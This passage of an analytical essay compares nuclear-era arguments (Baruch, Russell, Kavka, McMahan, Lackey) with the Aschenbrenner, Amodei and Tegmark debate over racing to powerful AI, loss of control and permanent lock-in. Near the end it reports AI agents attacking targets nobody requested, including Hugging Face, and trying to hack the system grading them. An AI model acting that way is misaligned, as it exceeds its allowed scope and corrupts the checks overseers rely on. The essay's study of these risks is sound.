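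In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and license harmless uses. Nobody else could lawfully do dangerous work, so an inspector who found another body running such a plant would immediately know something was wrong. Only the Authority would study atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could recognise misuse only if it knew more than any government. Goldstein and Salib want the joint AI laboratory they propose to lead the world for a similar reason.

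Baruch admitted that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift and certain punishment, with no country able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed his own plan. Soviet diplomats wanted a ban on producing and using atomic weapons to come first. In October Molotov, the foreign minister, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these exchanges from Stalin's papers.

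The two governments were arguing largely about who should take the risk. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet timetable required the United States to renounce its bombs before it could be sure that nobody else was making them. Russell later added that Soviet leaders could expect to lose almost any vote in the United Nations, and so had reason to fear an authority they could not block. He thought amendments might have met their objections, but that Moscow refused even to discuss them.

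The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and according to OSTI's *International Control*, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, and they find that the American administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946. The best chance may have come in 1944, while the Soviet Union was still an ally and nobody had used the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about a post-war arms race to Churchill that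 May and to Roosevelt in August. Neither acted on them, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to an early approach.

Americans had less to fear from a breakdown of international control than participants in the debate suggested. Baruch wanted to spread the atomic plants around the world, so if the Soviet Union had seized one, the Americans could have seized another, and they already knew how to make bombs. Cheating might have given the Soviet Union a dangerous lead of some months, but it is hard to see how that would have let it rule everyone else permanently.

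### Russell's ultimatum

Russell thought the West should use its monopoly on the bomb while it had one. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, published twelve days after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe". That November, he told the House of Lords that nuclear weapons would become cheaper and more destructive, and that treaties against them were useless because a country planning for war would lose more by obeying than by cheating. He believed that only an international body with a monopoly on the weapons could prevent war for good.

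In that speech Russell still hoped to persuade the Soviet Union. By 1947 he wanted the West to form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, stresses that Russell said publicly that he expected the threat to work, and that he asked Moscow to give up its right to arm and make war, but not its socialism.

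In April 1948 Russell ranked the possible outcomes, as Blitz recounts in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* The best was an agreement between America and the Soviet Union to divide the world into two zones and leave each other alone. The second best was an American victory in a war fought soon, the third was a Russian victory, and the worst was a war that ended in a draw. He thought the agreement unlikely because he believed Soviet offers of coexistence were insincere.

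Russell therefore feared a draw more than a Soviet victory, because after a draw both sides would prepare for another war, which might destroy humanity. This makes his argument different from one based purely on fear of a rival's permanent victory. American dominance appealed to him largely because it would end great wars, and he ranked even Soviet dominance above an endless series of them.

Russell (1948) took a harsher view in private, telling an American correspondent in *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Military strategists had told him that the Red Army could then overrun Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover, whatever the West did with aircraft and atomic bombs. He believed that most educated people there would die in labour camps and that the region would be lost to civilisation for centuries. He wrote, "Even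 at such a price, I think war would be worth while," though he preferred to wait until the West could defend its lines in Germany and Italy.

That November, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he gave a talk at Westminster School in London. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said the West had three choices if Soviet aggression continued. It could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win with frightful destruction, or submit. He called submission unthinkable and said the choice between the other two was clear. He was far more optimistic about an early war than in his letter in May, when he had expected one to ruin Western Europe.

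Whether threatening war now is better than risking war later depends heavily on how likely the later war is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a later war would be three times as bad as an early one. If Moscow has an 80% chance of giving in to an ultimatum, the ultimatum carries a 20% chance of an early war, and waiting is worse if the chance of a later war is above about 7%. If Moscow has only a 10% chance of giving in, waiting is worse only if that chance is above 30%. On these figures, someone who thought the later war 20% likely should have supported Russell's policy of 1947, when he expected the Soviets to comply, and opposed the one in his letter of 1948.

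Russell expected a war, so on his own beliefs the ultimatum made sense either way. Others questioned those beliefs. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without humiliation, even when backing down was sensible. He recommended patient containment. Blitz finds no sign that Russell answered him. Einstein shared Russell's wish for a world government but wanted to invite the Soviets to join, go ahead without them if they refused, and let them join later.

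American officials also considered starting a war but rejected the idea in NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950. Blitz quotes their view that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that a surprise attack was just, and that victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. The same objection applies to the world government Russell hoped for. If imposed by bombing, it would have had to rule people who had good reason to hate it.

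### What Russell later said

In 1953 Russell denied that he had supported a preventive atomic war and called the story a Communist invention. The next year Marseille published the 1948 letter. In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell accepted that he had advocated preventive war and said he did not repent of it. He said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In his autobiography he again wrote that in 1948 he had thought them very likely to yield, and claimed to have forgotten giving the advice.

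The letter to Marseille contradicts the first of these claims, and Perkins finds the second hard to believe, since Russell had referred to his old policy in print in 1951. Perkins suspects a mixture of bad memory and embarrassment about the letter. Blitz is more lenient and thinks years of hostile questions led Russell to misdescribe his record. They also differ over whether to call his policy preventive war or a conditional threat, though Perkins later said he did not much care which term people used. Both distinguish the policy from a demand for an immediate attack, such as the one the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly made: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

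Threatening war is different from choosing it, but the difference is smaller than it looks. In 1947 Russell recommended a threat that he expected to succeed, but in May 1948 he recommended one that he expected to fail, which meant choosing war.

### After the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, before the news had reached the West, Russell published an article urging the West to use its temporary advantage to insist on world government, if necessary to the point of war. The strategists he consulted in 1948 had told him that the Soviets would still have no bomb in a few years, an opinion he repeated to Marseille less than sixteen months before the test. Bush, Conant and the signatories of the Franck Report had predicted much more accurately how long the lead would last.

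Four years of monopoly did not give the United States anything like a decisive strategic advantage. It could not get the Soviet Union to accept inspections, and it did not prevent the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia or the blockade of Berlin. American leaders were unwilling to use the bomb to impose their will, and if they had, the Red Army could have taken Western Europe in response. Anyone who expects advanced AI to give its first owner lasting control has to explain why that lead would be larger than the American one, or why its owner would be more ruthless than American leaders were.

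Losing the American monopoly ended any prospect of a short war against an opponent without atomic bombs. It also intensified the arms race, and by 1954 the Americans had tested a hydrogen bomb roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. But it did not lead to Soviet world rule. The world settled into two blocs, the outcome Russell had liked best but thought unlikely, and four decades later Soviet communism collapsed. The collapse counts against the belief that Soviet world rule would have been permanent, although a Soviet Union with no rivals might have lasted longer.

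This history does not prove that waiting was safe. Russell's 1961 book describes American radar operators mistaking flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers taking off before anyone noticed the error. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that AI may differ from nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its strength, so a rival can catch up in the most important respect by gaining the same ability. They see no obvious point at which better AI would stop bringing an advantage.

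The Soviet bomb did not quickly change Russell's mind about what was worth fighting for. Russell (1950), in *BR to Anna Melissa Graves, 28 Dec. 1950*, still thought that a war would do less harm than a worldwide tyranny on the Soviet model, which he believed could easily spread. By 1961 he had changed his mind. He now argued that dreadful tyrannies had always been reformed or overthrown in time, and that even the worst form of communism might improve over later generations, whereas nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". Hydrogen bombs had made war more destructive, and he no longer believed that a Soviet victory would be permanent. Philosophers who later took up the ethics of deterrence had to decide what a country may threaten when both sides can carry out the threat.

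## Kavka on nuclear deterrence: choosing between nuclear war and Soviet domination

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Both relied on nuclear deterrence, the use of threats to retaliate to prevent an attack. If deterrence failed, hundreds of millions of people might die. If only the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, a war on that scale would become much less likely, but the Soviet Union might use its weapons to force an American surrender and dominate the world.

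In 1980 Gregory Kavka asked whether a utilitarian, who judges policies by their effects on everyone's well-being, should prefer nuclear deterrence or unilateral disarmament. He described deterrence as carrying a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and disarmament as carrying a greater risk of a lesser one, Soviet domination. He concluded that deterrence was permissible, even though it made nuclear war more likely than disarmament did.

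### Why the usual rules give poor advice

An expected utility calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, as the footrace illustrations did with invented figures. Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, explains why Kavka would not use one here. Kavka relied on people having some idea of which outcomes are more likely under which policy, but nobody reliably knows how probable nuclear war is. The result can depend on differences too small for anyone to judge. If disarmament carried a 20% chance of domination, and nuclear war were ten times as bad as domination, deterrence would be the better policy at a 1% chance of war but the worse one at 3%.

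Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores even the rough comparisons of likelihood that people can make. If all-out war is the worst outcome and can happen only when both sides have nuclear weapons, anyone following maximin would have to disarm, even if deterrence carried a one-in-a-million chance of war and disarmament made Soviet domination certain. Kavka thought neither rule could plausibly handle such a choice.

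### The disaster avoidance principle

Kavka wrote his own rule for choosing between potential disasters under what he called two-dimensional uncertainty. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, quotes his definition of the term, in which the chooser has no reliable figures for how good or bad the outcomes are, or for how probable they are, but is confident about their order. Kavka considered it rational in this position to "select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", and he called this the disaster avoidance principle.

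Both nuclear war and Soviet domination count as disasters, so the principle favours whichever policy gives the better chance of avoiding both. Kavka judged that war under deterrence was less likely than domination under disarmament, so he thought deterrence gave the better chance.

Invented figures show how the principle differs from an expected utility calculation, although Kavka's point was that nobody has such figures.

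| Outcome | Deterrence | Unilateral disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 1% |
| Soviet domination | 1% | 14% |
| Neither | 95% | 85% |

The disaster avoidance principle favours deterrence here, because deterrence carries a 5% chance of disaster and disarmament carries 15%. Expected utility also favours deterrence if war is up to about 4.3 times as bad as domination. If war is worse than that, expected utility favours disarmament, while the principle still favours deterrence.

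This makes the principle hard to accept when one disaster is far worse than the other. A patient would be foolish to choose a 2% chance of death over a 3% chance of losing a finger just because the chance of disaster is lower. The principle is more reasonable when both outcomes are so bad that avoiding both matters much more than which one happens.

Kavka conceded an exception for cases where nuclear war was highly probable under deterrence. Avoiding disaster would then be "a rather forlorn hope", he wrote, and making the disaster less severe would become more important. He thought the probability of war was low. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites his estimate as a sign of how much danger rivals will accept. Kennedy's figure was a rough guess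 of the kind Kavka distrusted, but a few crises with odds near it would make war under deterrence very likely.

McMahan found a gap in Kavka's argument, which compared war under deterrence with domination under disarmament. Deterrence could also end in domination, and disarmament could also end in nuclear war. Suppose deterrence carries a 4% chance of war and a 3% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% chance of war. If the chance of domination under disarmament is 14%, deterrence has the lower total risk, 7% against 15%. If that chance is only 5%, disarmament has the lower total risk, 6% against 7%. The four probabilities rank in the same order in both cases, so knowing their order is not enough to choose between the policies.

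Order is enough only if nuclear war under disarmament is also at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubted that it was, since the Soviet Union would have had little reason to destroy a country that could no longer attack it. Supporters of deterrence often warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal might let Moscow coerce Washington into surrender, which implies that domination was a real danger even under deterrence.

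### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Deterrence may be wrong even if it has the best consequences. A government that deters an attack by threatening to destroy enemy cities normally has to intend to carry out the threat. Many philosophers have held that if an act is wrong, intending it is wrong too. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny condemned nuclear deterrence largely because it required soldiers to be willing to commit mass murder.

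Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a deterrent intention is unlike other intentions, such as a plan to murder someone, because the person who forms it hopes never to act on it, and never will if the threat works. The intention can prevent a catastrophe by influencing the enemy, so Kavka thinks it can be right to form it even when retaliating would be wrong. He limits this to cases where the stakes are enormous, the alternative would probably bring grave injustice, and the agent runs at most a small risk of doing the evil act. He admits that a rational and good person could not form such an intention, and might have to become less good to prevent the disaster.

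The argument has some force even for opponents of deterrence. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, Lackey (1986) imagines a country that can cut its chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 90% to 10% only by building a machine that is certain to retaliate. The country would never strike first, and retaliation would not kill many more people than an attack on an undefended country would. Lackey thinks many people would consider the machine permissible. He thinks the main objection to nuclear deterrence has to come from its risks.

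### Lackey's count of lives

Douglas Lackey had set out that objection in 1982. He compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely one under unilateral disarmament, a Soviet attack on a country that cannot reply. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises his estimate that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. Judged by the number of deaths, deterrence is better only if it makes war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack would be under disarmament. If the chance of an attack under disarmament were 3%, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 0.2%. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that effective.

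Lackey was answering a different question from Kavka's. He compared two ways people might die in a nuclear war, and his figure of fifteen leaves out Soviet domination. He acknowledged that disarmament might expose the United States to nuclear blackmail, but dealt with that separately. Someone who considers domination a disaster in its own right has to count it among the harms of disarmament, and deterrence can then be worthwhile even if it falls short of the fifteenfold reduction.

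The result also depends on how likely an attack would be without deterrence. Some defenders of deterrence thought the Soviets would almost certainly attack a disarmed West. If the probability of such an attack were 90%, deterrence would only have to keep the chance of war below 6%. In his review of Kenny, Lackey says he would rather argue at length that such a high estimate is false than reply, as Kenny did, that nobody knows the probabilities. Kavka's rule also assumes that the probabilities are unknown, whereas Lackey thought people could know enough to reject some estimates.

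Russell Hardin and Kavka replied to Lackey in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in the summer of 1983. Hardin compared unilateral disarmament with disarmament by both sides, and Kavka's reply was titled "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament". Lackey responded to both in the same issue, in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Hardin's comparison matters for any later use of the debate because a successful argument for deterrence over unilateral disarmament has little bearing on a treaty that disarms both sides. A person can think it reckless for one country to disarm alone and still want such a treaty.

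By 1985 Lackey had moved to an argument about fairness. Only about a third of the world's people lived in countries with nuclear arsenals, but everyone else shared the danger and could not impose a comparable one in return. Lackey compared this with American drivers, who killed about 20,000 people a year. The cold and darkness after a nuclear war might kill 200 million people outside the United States, so deterrence would have to last 10,000 years without a catastrophe before its average yearly toll on foreigners fell to that of driving at home. Lackey thought nobody could honestly expect that. The comparison needs no precise probability, which makes it harder to dismiss with Kavka's point about unreliable estimates. But it assumes that deterrence imposes a new danger on foreigners, while supporters of deterrence believed that it also protected many of them from Soviet rule.

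### Better dead than red

The public argued about the same choice in slogans. "Better dead than red" meant that nuclear war was preferable to Soviet domination, and "better red than dead" meant the opposite. In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, an article about his Dartmouth College course, Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) calls the first slogan ambiguous. Most of his students thought all-out war would be worse for most people in the world than Soviet domination.

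Part of the ambiguity is about whose lives are in question. Someone who says "better dead than red" may mean only that they would personally rather die than live under communism. McMahan thought this far too narrow a basis for choosing a policy that could kill everyone else. Even a ranking of outcomes for one's own country leaves out people in neutral countries and the enemy's country, and everyone not yet born. Bertrand Russell came close to "better dead than red" in October 1945, when he wrote that he would prefer atomic war to universal rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, calls Russell's choice between war and Soviet domination a false dilemma.

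McMahan argued that appeals to liberty do not justify the slogan. People who found life under Soviet rule not worth living could still choose death, but people who wanted to live could not choose to survive a nuclear war. He also doubted that Western freedoms would survive such a war, since any government that emerged afterward would probably be authoritarian. For many people outside the West, Soviet domination might have been no worse than the regimes they already had. He asked whether a dissident would rather live in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally.

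Knowing whether war or domination is worse does not settle which policy to choose, because nobody making nuclear policy chooses between certain death and certain subjection. Someone who thinks war is three times as bad as domination would rather be red than dead, but given the probabilities in the table above, they should still support deterrence. Its expected harm is 13, compared with 17 for disarmament, on a scale where certain domination scores 100. Now suppose instead that domination is twice as bad as war, that deterrence carries a 20% chance of war and a 5% chance of domination, and that disarmament carries a 1% chance of war and a 10% chance of domination. Someone who would rather be dead than red should then disarm, because deterrence makes war so much more likely. The slogan "better dead than red" leaves out these probabilities, but the strategists who later proposed deterring bids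 for AI dominance by threatening sabotage warned that it could still guide a race.

### What changes if humanity can outlive one of the disasters

McMahan used the ranking as one premise in a longer argument. He held that nuclear war would be a much greater evil than Soviet domination, and that disarmament would reduce the probability of war and not increase the probability of domination by a significantly larger amount. He argued that such a policy is better unless it has other disadvantages large enough to cancel the gain. He wanted the United States to replace its nuclear weapons with non-nuclear defences, such as stronger conventional forces or a territorial militia.

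He gave several reasons why deterrence was likely to fail within decades. False alarms were common, and each side was building weapons accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles on the ground, which gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Deterrence also drove a research race, because each side feared that the other might discover something that would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Early work on missile defences had led to missiles with several warheads, which increased the fear of a first strike.

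His estimate of the probability of domination is easier to dispute. He thought Soviet blackmail would provoke the Americans to rearm, and that Moscow could hardly govern a large country united in hostility to communism. But Japan surrendered in 1945 within days of two atomic bombings, and a disarmed country might not have time to rebuild an arsenal. McMahan accepted that disarmament might make domination significantly more likely, and that the probability of domination was a matter of speculation. He also conceded that deterrence might be the rational choice if disarmament made domination nearly certain.

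The distinctive part of his argument concerns people who do not yet exist. A nuclear war might end humanity, but people could survive Soviet domination and eventually see it end. Some of his opponents replied that extinction would deprive future people of nothing, since they would never exist, while domination would make their lives worse. McMahan answered with an observation by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A Soviet victory would change who married whom and when they conceived their children. After some generations, no one alive would have existed without that victory. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that it had made them worse off.

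Any reason to spare distant generations from Soviet rule must therefore rest on the overall quality of the future, not on harm to particular people. From that impersonal standpoint, McMahan thought the existence of future people with lives worth living clearly mattered more than their freedom from Soviet domination, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

McMahan then argued that people have a moral reason to bring good lives into existence. Creating a person who will be utterly miserable is wrong because it harms that person. By the same reasoning, creating a person whose life is worth living benefits that person, and there is some moral reason to provide benefits. If this were the only reason to prevent extinction, extinction would be no worse than failing to settle a second planet with an equally large population. He thought extinction was worse because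 it would also end the development of human culture and deprive many present activities of their meaning.

Many people deny that there is a reason to create happy people, but McMahan's reasons about culture and meaning do not depend on it. If extinction is bad enough, even a small chance of it can make a war worse than Soviet domination. Suppose extinction is 1,000 times as bad as a period of domination. A war with a 1% chance of causing extinction is then at least ten times as bad as domination, even without counting its other victims. With the table's probabilities, a ratio of ten makes disarmament better than deterrence, although the disaster avoidance principle still favours deterrence. When McMahan wrote his essay in 1983, most scientists seemed to think extinction unlikely. By the time it appeared, research on nuclear winter had convinced him that the danger was much greater.

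McMahan thought a smaller arsenal, just large enough to guarantee retaliation, might be better than both unilateral disarmament and the existing policy. It would make extinction less likely, and if the weapons were safe from attack, it need not make Soviet domination more likely. Kavka compared only two policies, so his argument cannot rule out a third that is better than both.

### From nuclear war to loss of control

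In an AI version of Kavka's choice, racing replaces deterrence, and its risk is loss of control rather than nuclear war. A settlement or one side's decision to hold back replaces disarmament, and its risk is a rival's permanent victory rather than Soviet domination. But deterrence succeeds if nobody uses the weapons, while a state can win an AI race only by building and running the system that might escape its control. Kavka's defence of threats that nobody carries out therefore does not extend to racing, and neither does his assumption that success would preserve the status quo.

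A rival's decisive victory and a takeover by misaligned AI may be closer in severity than Soviet domination and nuclear war were, but few people would call them equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model in which states consider decisive defeat by a rival exactly as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. It acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If defeat is less bad than the model assumes, a state has less reason to race to prevent it, but also loses less if it races and is beaten. According to the paper, this smaller loss would probably make breaking an agreement more tempting in some cases, particularly when AI catastrophe is unlikely.

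Ranking the likelihoods is harder still. Kavka could assume that domination was improbable under deterrence, because a country that can retaliate is difficult to conquer. But a state that races can lose, and, as in the footrace, its chances of defeat and of losing control both count against racing. The disaster avoidance principle therefore supports racing much more strongly when a state has a commanding lead. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, another disaster that counts against racing.

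The model of the AI race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. The paper first describes a nuclear standoff in which each side survives if it waits. If *π* is the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the cost of attacking, a state should strike only for a prize worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With an 80% chance of success and *I* at zero, the prize must be worth over a quarter of the damage, so a more destructive war requires a larger prize. In the AI race, by contrast, the model assumes that waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy.

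If that assumption is right, a state that holds back alone raises the risk of rival lock-in without gaining any safety. The assumption fails if restraint also slows the rival, either through an agreement or because the rival was racing mainly out of fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a state can reasonably decline to race, and that the best outcome is for neither side to race. Anyone unsure which view is right lacks the confident ranking of probabilities that Kavka's principle requires.

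An advocate of racing might respond by estimating the probabilities, but would then need a different argument, because Kavka's disaster avoidance principle is for people without reliable estimates. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for concentrating on bad scenarios: dislike of options whose probabilities are unclear, and a policy of giving worse scenarios extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. The second, a concave valuation, can still guide someone who has reliable estimates, but they must then weigh how bad each disaster is, which Kavka's principle leaves out.

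Permanence changes the comparison most, because McMahan could treat Soviet domination as a disaster that later generations would outlive, while a rival's lock-in would never end. Suppose a permanent tyranny would destroy half the value of humanity's future and extinction would destroy all of it. Extinction would then be only twice as bad, and if racing and settlement had the table's probabilities for deterrence and disarmament, racing would be better on expected utility as well as under Kavka's principle. That result assumes that racing carries only a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of defeat, which few people who worry about an even race would accept.

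Whether extinction is worse than domination depends on what life under the regime would be like. McMahan's case for preferring domination assumed that people under it would have lives worth living. If a permanent regime filled the future with people whose lives were worse than never existing, his principle against creating miserable lives would count in favour of extinction. Losing control of AI might also leave people alive in terrible conditions instead of causing extinction.

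## Aschenbrenner and Amodei: the proposal that democracies reach powerful AI first

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his online book *Situational Awareness* that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end, so the United States had to build superintelligence before China did. Four months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should be the first to build powerful AI. Both expected the winner to offer its rivals a deal, and both came to think that the leader could use its lead time to make AI safe.

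### Aschenbrenner's case for a two-year lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the book's chapter on China, Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's, and the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. He expects AI that does its own research to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead would equal twenty years of ordinary progress. He thinks the leader could then defeat even a nuclear power, for example by finding and sinking its submarines before they could fire.

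A lead in research may not become a lead in weapons. The coalition of 1991 had already built its weapons, whereas a country that designs better drones still has to manufacture them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If either view is right, a country that lost the race would be in danger but not permanently defeated.

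Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory mainly because of how long it might last, with obedient robots enforcing a dictator's rule and constant surveillance detecting dissent. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes the danger as a stable totalitarian regime covering the whole world. Aschenbrenner values freedom partly because he does not know which values are right and wants people to remain able to argue and change course. He thinks permanent rule by even a well-meaning dictator would be a disaster.

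Aschenbrenner does not think a narrow American win would be much better. With a two-month lead, he argues, both sides would rush through the intelligence explosion without checking whether they could control what they were building, and new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence. With a two-year lead, the United States could give up part of it, for instance to spend extra months on alignment research.

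The last step is to negotiate with China and other adversaries, once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in their internal affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return they would accept safety rules and limits on who could build such systems. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would have no hope of winning, and he wants Washington to make the offer before they become desperate enough to attack American AI projects.

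Aschenbrenner considers a treaty before that point fanciful. Either side could break it and sprint to superintelligence within months, and each would fear that the other was about to. Goldstein and Salib later designed their joint laboratory to reduce that temptation. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that a treaty is likely to break down while either side can still win, but unlikely to do so once one side has won.

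### Amodei's entente

Amodei set out his strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay describes what AI could do for medicine, poverty and economic growth. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy in the same way, so he thought democracies would have to make sure that it did.

Amodei called his proposal an "entente strategy", a term he took from the RAND Corporation. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, expanding quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. As quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, he wanted the coalition to have "robust military superiority" and to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. The remaining adversaries would become isolated until they were better off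 giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology.

Both plans postpone a settlement until one side can largely dictate its terms. Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese government alone at home, while Amodei's coalition would ask its partners to help spread democracy. The Communist Party would find Aschenbrenner's offer much easier to accept, but that offer could leave more than a billion people under a government that AI had made impossible to remove. It would therefore only partly satisfy someone who fears permanent tyranny because of the suffering it causes.

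The losing side would also have to believe the offer. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could promise not to interfere, then break its word without fear of retaliation. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about Baruch's timetable. China could demand something the winner could not take back, such as a large stock of computing power, but handing it over would reduce the dominance that was supposed to make the deal possible.

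Distrust would also increase the danger, raised by Goldstein and Salib, that the side falling behind would attack. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI. So while the lead that Aschenbrenner regards as a safety margin was growing, it could also increase the danger of war.

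### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei that October in an essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that Amodei's entente proposal wrongly assumed AGI's owner would control it, when researchers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the race to AGI a suicide race because, he said, both sides would lose if either one finished, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

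His alternative was "tool AI", meaning systems that do particular jobs and stay under human control. Each government would impose safety standards on its own companies to avoid losing power to a machine, and the two governments could later press other countries to do the same. This requires less trust than a treaty because each side would be acting in its own interest.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely the builder of AGI is to lose control of it. If the chance is 90%, it hardly matters who builds it. If the chance is 10%, there will probably be a human winner, and it matters a great deal who that is. Amodei takes the second view in his later essays, arguing that developers can make the risk very small if they build carefully.

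Even if the risk is high, Amodei can argue that restraint would not improve safety if, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes, the rival will go ahead anyway. But Tegmark expects Beijing to restrain its developers out of self-interest. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some in the Communist Party share his fear, but it does not suggest that they would slow down.

### From unipolar advantage to pacing

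Amodei wrote about China again in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. In an essay on export controls, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. He expected both superpowers to have such systems if China could get the chips; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

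*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, describes Amodei's fear in more detail. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to act ten times as fast as a person. If one country's military controlled them and no other country had anything similar, he thinks the others would fare like mice in a war against humans. He worries most that the Chinese Communist Party might use AI to seize power, because China is second in AI, autocratic and already a surveillance state. He also worries, to a lesser degree, that democratic governments and AI companies might do so.

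Amodei argues that the existing balance of power might not hold against an opponent with powerful AI. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter such an opponent, which might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches. The opponent might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there would be no obvious moment to retaliate. Other countries could defend themselves with comparable AI, but the country that was ahead when AI began to build its successors might extend its lead.

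Amodei adds that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still use it to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. An agreement that divided power between the United States and China could therefore prevent world conquest and still allow permanent tyranny in part of the world. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to limit such abuses as well as defend themselves, which goes further than Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

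In that essay he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. He wanted democracies to stop selling China chips, chip-making tools and data centres. That would slow China for a few years and give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. At this stage he had in mind only a slight slowing of their pace.

By September he wanted much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network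 of hijacked computers. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

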